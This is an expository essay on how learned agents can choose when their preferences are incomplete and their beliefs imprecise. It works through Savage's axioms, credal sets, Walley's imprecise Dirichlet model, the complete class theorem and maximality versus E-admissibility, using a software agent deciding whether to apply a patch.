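# How learned agents should act on partially ordered preferences and ambiguous beliefs

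## Preferences with gaps and beliefs with ranges

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. In the standard version of the theory, the agent can compare any two options and attach a single probability to any event. A program that learns its goals and beliefs from limited examples may be unable to do either. Decision theorists call an agent's preferences *incomplete*, or partially ordered, when it has no ranking for some pairs of options, not even a tie. They speak of *ambiguity* when it does not express its uncertainty as a single probability. They have proposed several rules for these cases, and different rules can lead to different choices in the same situation.

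### States, acts and expected utility

Most work on the subject starts from a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk when it might rain. *States* of the world are the things the agent does not control and is unsure about, here rain or no rain, and a set of states is an *event*. *Outcomes* are what the agent cares about, such as a miserable wet stroll. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state. Going out without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Taking the umbrella yields a comfortable stroll either way.

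A utility function u scores the outcomes, and a probability function P weights the states. The expected utility of an act f is the weighted sum

U(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

with one term for each state. Suppose the very comfortable stroll has utility 10, the comfortable one 6 and the wet one 0. If the probability of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which beats the 6 from taking it. If the probability is 0.5, the comparison is 5 against 6 and the order flips.

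Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with one probability function and one utility function. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function once someone fixes its zero and unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved a similar theorem in 1944 for lotteries with known probabilities.

*Completeness* is the axiom that, for any two acts A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent and the acts tie. If neither holds, the acts are *incomparable*, which the axiom rules out. Whether it is reasonable to rule this out depends on what a preference is. Some economists take preferences to be just choices, so completeness automatically holds, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a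 preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On that view, it is far from obvious that an agent must have a judgment about, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. The founders of the theory were not committed to the axiom as a description of real agents. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, count von Neumann and Morgenstern among those who soon recognised that a decision maker cannot always compare the alternatives.

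The *Archimedean axiom*, also called continuity, requires that nothing matter infinitely more than anything else. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, the axiom implies that some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, A could be death, B the status quo and C a gain of ten dollars. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. If the status quo has utility 0, the ten dollars 1 and death minus ten million, the lottery is worth taking whenever the chance of death is below about one in ten million. If an agent refuses the lottery at every chance of death above zero, no finite utility for death can represent its preferences.

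An agent can violate either axiom while satisfying the other. It might rank every pair of acts and still give one goal infinite priority over the rest, or it might have no infinite priorities and still be unable to rank some pairs.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent prefers neither of two options when they are tied or when there is a gap in its preferences that makes them incomparable. The two cases differ in how the agent responds when one option gets slightly better. If A and B are tied, the agent should prefer A after any improvement to it, however small, but if they are incomparable, it may still prefer neither.

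The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer (A) and one as a clarinettist (B). Neither seems better. A small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, gives an option A+ that is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But most people who were torn between A and B are still torn between A+ and B, so A and B are not equally good. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. A version for preferences goes back to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce credited one to Howard Raiffa.

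Some critics reject this conclusion, holding that one career is in fact better and the chooser merely does not know which. Others, most prominently John Broome, hold that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that these are borderline cases. Chang herself holds that such options are comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". These disputes are about value, and they bear less directly on an agent's preferences. Someone who thinks the lawyer's career is better by an undetectable amount can still agree that the chooser currently has no ranking and that a small raise does not supply one. Here, "incomparable" means only that the agent neither prefers one of the acts nor is indifferent between them.

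The test is also a reply to the economists' complaint that a gap makes no difference to behaviour. A gap can make a visible difference once A+ is on offer too, though not in a single choice between A and B.

### How two utilities or two probabilities make a gap

The simplest way to build a gap is to give the agent two utility functions and let it prefer one act to another only when both agree. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a numerical example in which a person judges acts on two scales. Act X scores 9.47 on the first scale and 3.05 on the second. Act Y scores 7.25 and 1.79, so the person prefers X. Act Z scores 9.1 and 8.88, slightly lower than X on the first scale but much higher on the second, so the person has no preference between X and Z. Adding 0.2 to both of Z's scores raises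 the first only to 9.3, which is still below X's, so the person still has no preference, as the test predicts.

An agent may likewise hold a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Decision theorists call this a *credal set*. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, notes that the set is usually convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and who together make up the agent's belief. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any function in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. An act therefore has a range of expected utilities rather than one value. This is a natural way to describe a bet on an urn whose mix of colours is unknown, the case Daniel Ellsberg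 made famous.

An example from a summer-school course, Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, shows how such a set arises from ordinary data. A doctor has blood samples from eight people and must choose between two treatments, whose effectiveness depends on blood group:

| Treatment | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

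An expensive test finds that, of eight people, three have blood group A, two have B, one has AB and two have O. Using those frequencies as probabilities, treatment 1 has an expected effectiveness of 3.6/8 and treatment 2 has 3.7/8, so treatment 2 is slightly better. A cheap test cannot distinguish A from B, and shows only that five of the eight have one or the other. If all five are A, treatment 1 scores 3.4/8 and treatment 2 scores 3.9/8. If all five are B, the scores are reversed. A doctor who used the cheap test still knows the exact frequencies of AB and O, but cannot rank the treatments from the data.

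To compare two acts, one has to compare them under each probability in the set, because their ranges alone can mislead. In the cheap-test case, both treatments range from 3.4/8 to 3.9/8, but they are not tied, because whenever one is at its highest value the other is at its lowest. Conversely, a bet on an event of unknown probability and the same bet with a penny added have ranges that overlap almost entirely, yet the second is better under every probability in the set.

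An agent can have both a range of probabilities and a range of utilities. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) distinguishes models with many probabilities and one utility, models with one probability and many utilities, models with a separate set of each, and models that pair particular probabilities with particular utilities. The last kind suits a panel of experts who differ in both their forecasts and their values.

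### Why an agent that learns has gaps

Nau gives three reasons why completeness may fail: information about the preferences may be partial, the decision maker may have limited ability to tell options apart, or several decision makers may disagree. All three apply to a program that learns from people.

The most obvious cause of gaps in preferences and ranges in beliefs is a shortage of data. A few past cases fit many different probabilities, and a few recorded choices fit many different utility functions. More data will often resolve gaps and ranges of this kind.

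Conflicting human judgments are harder to handle because the usual way of collecting them hides the conflict. Developers of large language models commonly show a person two answers, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to predict the replies. Benavoli and colleagues observe that the person must pick one, and cannot report that she finds them incomparable. She may pick the other one on another day. A standard model of noisy choice puts the probability of picking z over y at Φ((ν(z) − ν(y)) / (√2·σ)), where ν is the person's single utility function, σ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the utilities are equal, the formula gives one half. A learner that fits this model to an even split will therefore treat the answers as about equally good, even if the person finds them incomparable. If someone then improves one answer slightly, the reward model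 will rank that answer higher, while the person may be as undecided as before.

Benavoli and colleagues distinguish indecision caused by conflicting utility functions from indecision caused by a difference too small to notice. The second kind may affect a person with only one utility function, and a large enough difference in utility resolves it. When two utility functions conflict, a large difference on one does not settle the choice if the other still favors the opposite option.

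The agent's model of the world also leaves things out. The same paper describes an assistant that handles refunds for an online shop. Its states record the price of the item, whether it works and whether the customer is telling the truth. They don't record whether a courier dropped the parcel. The assistant can still compute an expected utility to several decimal places, but the figure covers only the possibilities those states describe.

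Some gaps and ranges have causes other than limited computing power or poor self-knowledge. Isaac Levi argued that an agent may decline to name a number out of a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Defenders of precise probability reply that an ideal agent would always have a number, and that ranges reflect only the limits of real agents.

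### A patch that may not be compatible

We will compare the rules using one small example. A software agent maintains a computer system and has received a patch that may be incompatible with it. The agent can apply the patch at once, run a limited trial, ask a person, or hold off. Applying the patch is worth 10 if it is compatible and −10 if it is not. The trial is worth 7 if the patch is compatible and −6 if it is not. Asking delays a good patch and takes up someone's time, so it is worth 5 if the patch is compatible and −2 if it is not. Holding off is worth 0 either way. The agent has seen three comparable cases, and the patch was compatible in two of them.

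The agent must now assign a probability to compatibility. The observed frequency is 2/3, but it comes from very few cases, only three. Peter Walley devised the *imprecise Dirichlet model* for such situations. His standard problem in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* is a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown at the start, including which colours are possible. He wanted conclusions that would not depend on how the possibilities had been divided up beforehand.

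With only two possibilities the method is short enough to work through. Let θ be the unknown long-run share of compatible patches. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior distribution over θ, and a convenient family of priors has densities proportional to

θ^(st − 1) · (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1).

Here t, between 0 and 1, is the statistician's initial estimate of θ, and s is the weight that the estimate carries, in units of observations. Two successes and one failure multiply the density by θ²(1 − θ). The result belongs to the same family, and its average, which is the probability p that the next patch is compatible, is

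p = (2 + st) / (3 + s).

Walley keeps all the values of t, whereas a conventional Bayesian would now choose one. With s = 2 the formula becomes (2 + 2t)/5, and as t runs from 0 to 1, p runs from 2/5 to 4/5. That interval is the agent's credal set. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Hutter, 2009) gives the general bounds, which are n₁/(n + s) and (n₁ + s)/(n + s) after n cases with n₁ successes.

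Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that s acts as a number of unseen extra observations. With s = 2 and 2 successes in 3 observed cases, the agent's probability of success ranges from 2/5, if both unseen cases were failures, to 4/5, if both were successes. The interval runs from 0 to 1 before any data arrive, and its width after n cases is s/(n + s). With 200 successes in 300 cases, it would shrink to between 0.662 and 0.669. A single prior gives one probability, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Bernard points out that the usual neutral priors give a probability of one half both before any data and after 100 successes and 100 failures.

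The choice of s is a matter of judgment, and it affects the answer. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. As s approaches 0, the agent trusts the observed frequency, and as s grows without limit, it learns nothing from the data. With s = 1, the interval for the patch would be 1/2 to 3/4. Even s = 2 may be too small in some settings. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that this value makes the model learn too fast about kinds of event that have not yet occurred in the data. The patch agent has seen both successes and a failure, so this finding does not apply directly, but it is a reason not to treat 2/5 and 4/5 as hard limits. The method also assumes that the three past cases resemble the new one.

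To get each action's expected utility, we weight the utilities of its two outcomes by p and 1 − p and add them. Applying the patch gives 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, and the other actions work the same way. Each expected utility is a straight line in p, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the interval.

| Act | Compatible | Incompatible | Expected utility | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.8 |
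|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| Trial | 7 | −6 | 13p − 6 | −0.8 | 4.4 |
| Ask | 5 | −2 | 7p − 2 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Hold off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking ranks first and applying the patch ranks last at the low end of the range, but at the high end applying it ranks first and holding off ranks last.

There are four main proposals for what the agent should do with a table like this. It could settle on one probability and one utility function and maximise expected utility. It could accept that some acts can't be ranked against each other, and rule out only those that another act beats under every probability and utility function the agent takes seriously. It could guard against the worst case by choosing the act whose lowest expected utility over the interval is highest. Or it could put its hypotheses or its goals in strict order of priority, so that a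 lower one counts only when acts tie on all the higher ones. Lexicographic probability systems formalise this last idea.

Whichever proposal the agent follows, it must treat some events as settled in order to act. One assumption behind the table, for example, is that the record of two successes in three cases is accurate, while the patch's compatibility is left open. The agent therefore needs a principled account of when an event is settled and when it is merely very probable.

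## The case for one probability and one utility

The standard proposal in economics is to maximise expected utility with one probability function and one utility function. Its supporters usually call themselves Bayesians. They accept that these probabilities and utilities can be hard to find, but argue that the agent will have to act whether or not it finds them, and that every act accepts some risks to avoid others. They argue that an agent that trades risks against each other at inconsistent rates will end up with less than it could have had.

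### Measuring a belief with an urn

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann showed in 1963 how to derive a probability from an agent's preferences. Suppose the patch agent must choose between two bets with the same prize. One wins if the patch is compatible, and the other wins if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The agent knows what share of the balls are red. If 1 per cent are red, it will presumably bet on the patch, and if 99 per cent are red, it will bet on the urn. The share at which it is indifferent between the bets is its probability that the patch is compatible.

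HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* sets out axioms under which an agent maximises expected utility with a single probability function. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and Archimedean. They must also satisfy *independence*, which means that an agent that prefers f to g still does so when each has the same chance of being replaced by a third act h. Another axiom, state-independence, requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Finally, the agent must not be indifferent to everything.

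The argument uses completeness from the start. If the patch agent's credal set runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and the agent prefers a bet only when every probability in the set favours that bet, it will choose the urn when the share of red balls is above 0.8 and the patch when it is below 0.4. In between, it has no ranking. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one bet or be indifferent at every share. It can be indifferent at no more than one share, because more red balls always make the urn bet better, so the range with no strict preference shrinks to a single point.

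*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces Savage's theorem to two earlier lines of work. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from betting behaviour by taking the value of money for granted, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities by taking probabilities for granted. Savage derived both at once, without the urn. His first axiom is that preferences are complete and transitive. This is a large demand because, in the setup of *Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), the acts to be ranked include every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even those nobody could ever offer. Savage's best-known axiom is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them depends only on their outcomes inside it.

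Savage's theorem gives no reason to obey its axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems can't justify expected utility maximisation at all. The derived probability also need not match what the agent believes, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that a match is often the best explanation of the agent's preferences. A Bayesian who wants to persuade someone with gaps in their preferences needs to show that the gaps leave that person worse off.

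### Undominated rules

The statistician Abraham Wald gave an argument of that sort. One decision rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and a rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under certain conditions, a statistician needs to consider only the rules that are best on average for some prior (a probability distribution over the states). For any other rule, one of these does at least as well in every state. When the numbers of states, observations and acts are finite, this *complete class theorem* takes a simple form: every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior.

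*Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the proof for two states as a picture. In the patch example, each act can be plotted as a point, with its value if the patch is compatible on the horizontal axis and its value if the patch is incompatible on the vertical axis. Applying is at (10, −10), the trial at (7, −6), asking at (5, −2) and holding off at (0, 0). The agent may also randomise between acts, which makes every point on the line between two of them available. The available points fill a polygon.

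Asking is undominated, so no available point lies above it, to its right, or both. The polygon and the region of points that would improve on asking are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line can separate them. This line passes through (5, −2) and has the form ax + by = c, with the polygon on the side where ax + by is at most c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the region of improvements extends without limit upwards and to the right. Dividing both by their sum turns them into p and 1 − p, a probability for each state. Under these probabilities, all points on the line have the same expected utility and no available point has a higher one, so asking is the best act for that prior.

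The trial fares worse. None of the other three acts dominates it, but a mixture of two of them does. If the agent applies the patch with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.6, it can expect 7 in the compatible case, the same as the trial, and −5.2 in the incompatible case, against the trial's −6. No value of p makes the trial the best act. An agent that chose it because it looked like a sensible compromise would give up 0.8 in the incompatible case and gain nothing in the compatible case.

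Other arguments for precision use Dutch books and money pumps, which are series of bets or trades that leave an inconsistent agent worse off. Adam Elga has also used a pair of bets to argue for sharp probabilities. Dutch books and money pumps depend on hypothetical games, which abramdemski dislikes. The complete class theorem concerns the decision the agent actually faces, and a critic only has to point out a better option. In forum debates, defenders of the theorem add that nothing comparable singles out any of the rival rules. They also argue that a person torn between two careers may remain torn after a small raise because thinking the choice through may take more effort than the raise is worth, in which case an expected utility maximiser would toss a coin.

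Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem assumes completeness from the outset. The picture above gave each act a single number in each state, which leaves no room for gaps in the agent's values. A defender can partly answer this with abramdemski's version of the proof, which replaces states with people. It shows that a group choice maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. One could treat an agent's conflicting utility functions as the members. In Benavoli and colleagues' example, where act X is slightly better than act Z on the first scale and much worse on the second, X comes out ahead only if the first scale gets more than about 94 per cent of the weight. But each utility function must still be complete, and the theorem does not supply the weights.

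The result also depends on its conditions, which Wald called weak. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) describes the compactness and continuity assumptions in theorems of this family as strong. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a game in which the result fails. A whole number is hidden, and the player either passes, for a payoff of zero, or names a number. The player loses if it is the hidden number and wins otherwise. Passing is undominated, because any number might be the hidden one, but no prior makes passing best. If winning is worth b and losing is worth −a, naming a number has positive expected utility whenever its probability is below b/(a + b), and with infinitely many numbers, some must have a probability that low. The patch agent has only two states and four acts, so the result cannot fail for it in this way.

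For the patch agent, the more serious limitation is that the theorem does not determine which prior to use. Asking is best for every p from 2/7 to 8/13, or roughly 0.29 to 0.62. Applying is best above that range, and holding off is best below it. It is common for the same choice to be best under many priors. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* separates undominated estimators that are best under only one prior from those that are best under uncountably many.

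The theorem also does not require the agent to have only one probability. An agent could keep its whole interval from 0.4 to 0.8, choose by some other rule, and end up asking. An observer could describe the choice as maximising expected utility with p = 0.5, though the agent never singled out that number. A commenter on abramdemski's post called this a rationalisation of the choice, not a description of how the agent made it, and abramdemski largely agreed. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) makes the same point against dominance arguments in general. To avoid dominated strategies, an agent must behave *as if* it had some prior, but it does not have to specify one, and the prior that fits its behaviour may have nothing to do with its beliefs.

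Defenders answer that if the agent's whole plan has to look like one an expected utility maximiser would choose, its extra probabilities make little practical difference. That doesn't seem to follow, because the extra probabilities may help determine which plan it adopts. The theorem is a good reason to reject the trial, but a much weaker reason to replace the interval with a single probability.

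### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond has tried to derive completeness and the other axioms from a single idea about planning. His *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) draws on a story of Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. Either way he would end up with the same car, radio and total bill, so one of the two judgements is a mistake.

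Hammond generalises this to decision trees, which branch at choices, at chance events with known odds, and at uncertain events without known odds. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted by Grilo (2026), is a plain-language summary of Hammond's 1988 argument, written by an AI model and approved by Hammond. The main premises are that only consequences matter, so two trees that offer the same consequences must lead to the same acceptable results; that what the agent does at a choice point depends only on what still lies ahead; and that the agent's decision rule must cover every finite tree.

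Suppose an agent with gaps in its preferences would accept either A or B, and either A+ or B, but prefers A+ to A. It can first take A+ or move on to a choice between A and B. If it may move on for the sake of B, it may then take A, since A and B are both acceptable at that point. In a second tree, it can first take B or move on to a choice between A+ and A, so it never ends up with A. The same three consequences are available in both trees, but the acceptable results differ. Ruling out B when all three are available doesn't help, because in a third tree the agent could first take A or move on to a choice between A+ and B, where B would again be acceptable.

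Hammond proves that a family of preferences passes every such test if and only if it is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and a strengthened sure-thing principle. These conditions rule out incomparable options and ranges of probabilities, but they allow strict priorities, such as those of an agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome and only then maximises the chance of the best. Hammond needs a separate continuity condition to exclude such priorities. With that condition and a form of state-independence, he obtains expected utility with a single probability function that gives every state a positive probability.

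Hammond gets completeness from a definition. He assumes that at least one option in any pair is acceptable, citing Kenneth Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", and he counts the agent as indifferent if both are. Thornley rejects this step, since an agent may pick arbitrarily between options it cannot rank. The tree argument gives Hammond further support, because an agent that treats gaps as ties behaves differently in differently shaped trees. But the argument assumes that the past is irrelevant. An agent that refuses A because it remembers turning down A+ violates this premise without obviously doing anything foolish. In a comment on Grilo's post, DiGiovanni also objected that the theorem shows that one can represent the agent's behaviour as complete, not that the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. Grilo accepted that reading.

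### Averaging over the probabilities

Suppose the agent accepts that it should have one probability. It still needs a number. The Bayesian reply to ambiguity is that uncertainty about a probability is just more uncertainty, and the agent should treat it in the usual way. The agent puts a single prior on θ, the long-run share of compatible patches. If f(θ) is the density after the three cases, its probability is the average:

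p = ∫ θ·f(θ) dθ

If it starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ alike, then f(θ) = 12θ²(1 − θ) and p = 0.6. Another popular choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives p = 0.625. Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the results would not depend on whether one describes the unknown quantity as a share, as odds or in some other way.

| Prior over θ | p | Apply | Trial | Ask | Hold off |
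|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.600 | 2.000 | 1.800 | 2.200 | 0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.625 | 2.500 | 2.125 | 2.375 | 0 |

The agent asks under the first prior and applies the patch under the second. Both priors are conventional ways to express ignorance, and nothing known about patches favours either.

This disagreement will not trouble a Bayesian. Applying the patch beats asking by 13p − 8 in expected utility, which is zero at p = 8/13, and the two priors give probabilities just either side of that point, 0.6 and 0.625. If 0.625 is right, an agent that asks loses 0.125. If 0.6 is right, an agent that applies the patch loses 0.2. Two priors that give similar probabilities can disagree about the best act only when the acts are close in expected utility, so an agent that uses the wrong prior loses little. The disagreement also fades with data. After 200 successes in 300 cases, both priors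 give a probability of about 0.666, and both recommend applying the patch.

An agent can average over θ without discarding the weight of the evidence, because its distribution over θ still records how much new evidence would change p. Under the uniform prior, one more failure would lower p from 0.6 to 0.5 after three cases, but only from about 0.666 to 0.663 after 300. The agent can use this information to decide whether to gather more evidence. A single-prior agent never expects to regret gathering evidence that is free.

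Critics reply that "close in value" depends on the stakes. If one unit of utility is worth a million dollars, the two possible mistakes cost $125,000 and $200,000, and which one the agent risks depends on a convention about ignorance. The near-tie also results from averaging over p. At p = 0.4, applying is worse than asking by 2.8, and at p = 0.8 it is better by 2.4. Someone who thinks the evidence supports nothing narrower than that interval will conclude that the two acts could differ a lot in either direction. Putting a probability distribution over the two priors doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then needs weights for the priors and has no more evidence for those.

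The Bayesian can fairly object that the interval also depends on a convention, the choice of Walley's s. But the intervals for s = 1 and s = 2 both contain 8/13, so with either value the three cases don't settle whether applying is better than asking. The single-prior agent gets an answer from the same three cases only because of the prior its designer picked.

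## The case for leaving options unranked

The patch agent could instead accept that three cases do not settle whether to apply the patch or ask a person, and leave those two acts unranked. People who favour this approach hold that an agent should prefer one act to another only when its evidence and values support that preference. Robert Aumann developed an early theory of incomplete preferences in 1962. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) quotes a passage in which he called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought that other axioms also misdescribe real people, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

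### Stopping where the reasons stop

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield apply the small-improvement argument to a woman who can save her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims, so saving her father has a small extra benefit, but this does not help her choose. If reason required completeness, she would have to value one parent's survival more than the other's, or else choose on the basis of the counselling. Bales and colleagues think it is reasonable for her to do neither. They add that completeness requires consistent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, which is more than a finite agent can compute, though they do not expect this argument to persuade defenders of the standard theory.

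Gaps in belief have a similar defence. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2010 that some preferences have special standing because their holder could convince other people of them. The patch agent could convince anyone who accepts its data and Walley's method that asking is better than holding off, but not that applying the patch is better than asking.

The support a preference needs may depend on the stakes. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that a decision maker lacks a preference exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. On a spare machine, the patch agent might rely on the observed frequency of 2/3, in which case applying the patch is best. On a live system, it might consider every value from 0.4 to 0.8, and then it cannot rank applying the patch against asking.

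### Sets of utilities and sets of probabilities

Under the *unanimity rule*, an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability and utility in the agent's sets. Economists and statisticians have shown that something like this rule follows from the usual axioms other than completeness.

Aumann studied lotteries with known probabilities. He found a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent prefers A to B. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody could tell from it which pairs those were. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. They proved that A is at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set.

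Truman Bewley did the same for beliefs in a paper that he first circulated in 1986. As Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, state it, the agent has one utility function u and a closed, convex set Π of probability functions, and

f is at least as good as g if and only if E_π[u(f)] ≥ E_π[u(g)] for every π in Π,

where E_π is the expected value under π. If the agent's preferences happen to be complete, Π shrinks to a single probability function and the standard theory returns.

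Allowing both kinds of gap at once is harder. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane represented preferences with both gaps by a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function. Nau points out that this set is usually not convex and may even consist of separate pieces, which rules out the simplest methods of proof.

An example with two experts shows why. On a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1, suppose the first expert gives compatibility a probability of 0.8 and a day's delay a utility of 0.2, while the second gives 0.4 and 0.8. Probability times utility for a delay with a compatible patch is then 0.16 for the first expert and 0.32 for the second, an average of 0.24. For a delay with an incompatible patch, the products are 0.04 and 0.48, an average of 0.26. The average probability of compatibility is 0.6, so the averaged expert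 values a delay at 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 if the patch is compatible and at 0.26/0.4 = 0.65 if it is not. Neither real expert thinks the value of a delay depends on whether the patch is compatible. Yet whenever both prefer one act to another, the averaged expert does too, so their shared preferences cannot rule out the averaged expert.

Nau therefore begins with a larger, convex set, in which utilities may depend on the state. He derives it for finitely many states and outcomes by dropping completeness and state-independence from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. Restoring the usual state-independence axiom guarantees only that the set contains at least one probability paired with a state-independent utility. He needs a stronger version of the axiom to represent the preferences by such pairs alone.

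Removing the uncertainty can show where a gap comes from. If the patch agent learned whether the patch was compatible, it would know what to do. But someone torn between careers in law and music may remain torn even after learning exactly how each would turn out. Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella showed in 2012 that, given independence and continuity, a weak form of completeness implies that all the gaps have the same source. The agent then has either many probability functions and one utility function, or one probability function and many utility functions.

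Bewley's agent still has transitive preferences. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a wider class that can violate transitivity as well as completeness. The "justifiable" preferences of Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper are at the opposite end of this class from Bewley's. Under them, f is at least as good as g if even one probability in the set favours it. This makes every pair of options comparable, but the preferences can be intransitive. For the patch agent, holding off would be at least as good as applying (at p = 0.4), and applying would be at least as good as asking (at p = 0.8), but holding off would not be at least as good as asking, because asking is better at every p.

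The general model has several credal sets, which Nakamura and Yanagita interpret as several selves. The agent finds f at least as good as g if at least one self's probabilities all favour f:

max over sets P of [ min over p in P of ( E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)] ) ] ≥ 0.

With a single set this is Bewley's model, and with one probability in each set it is Lehrer and Teper's. Nakamura and Yanagita restore part of transitivity by forbidding reversals among sure outcomes. An agent that prefers a sure 5 to a sure 0 cannot find the sure 0 at least as good as applying the patch and also find applying it at least as good as the sure 5. To meet this condition, the agent must add a second test, that every self has at least one probability favouring f. Because f must pass both tests, the agent is more cautious about ranking acts. If its preferences are complete, passing either test is enough, so it ranks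 acts more readily.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

An agent still has to act when its preferences or beliefs leave some options unranked. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, describe two rules for choosing with a set of probability distributions. Under Walley's rule, *maximality*, an act is permissible unless some available act has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Under Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Both rules extend to agents with several utility functions by applying the same tests to pairs of a distribution and a utility function.

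For the patch agent, the differences between acts matter more than the acts' separate values:

| Comparison | Difference in expected utility | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask minus hold off | 7p − 2 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Apply minus ask | 13p − 8 | −2.8 | 2.4 |
| Apply minus trial | 7p − 4 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| Trial minus ask | 6p − 4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |

Asking beats holding off throughout the interval, so both rules exclude holding off. The other three differences change sign within the interval, so no act unanimously beats applying, the trial or asking, and all three are therefore maximal.

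E-admissibility also excludes the trial, which is not the best act at any p. Applying is best when p is above 8/13 and asking is best when p is below it, so those two acts are E-admissible.

An agent that cannot tell which end of the interval to trust might reasonably choose the trial to limit its worst shortfall. The trial falls at most 1.6 short of the best act, whereas asking can fall short by 2.4 and applying by 2.8. But an agent that can randomise can do better than the trial by mixing applying and asking, as the complete class theorem implies. A fair coin toss between them gives 7.5 and −6, against the trial's 7 and −6, so the trial is not maximal for that agent either. The two rules therefore disagree about the trial only when the agent cannot randomise.

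### Choosing among the permitted acts

The simplest answer is that the agent may pick either of the remaining options, applying or asking. Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, permits any act that is best under at least one probability-utility pair in the agent's set. He argues that nothing supports a stricter requirement, as long as the description of each outcome includes the risk the agent runs.

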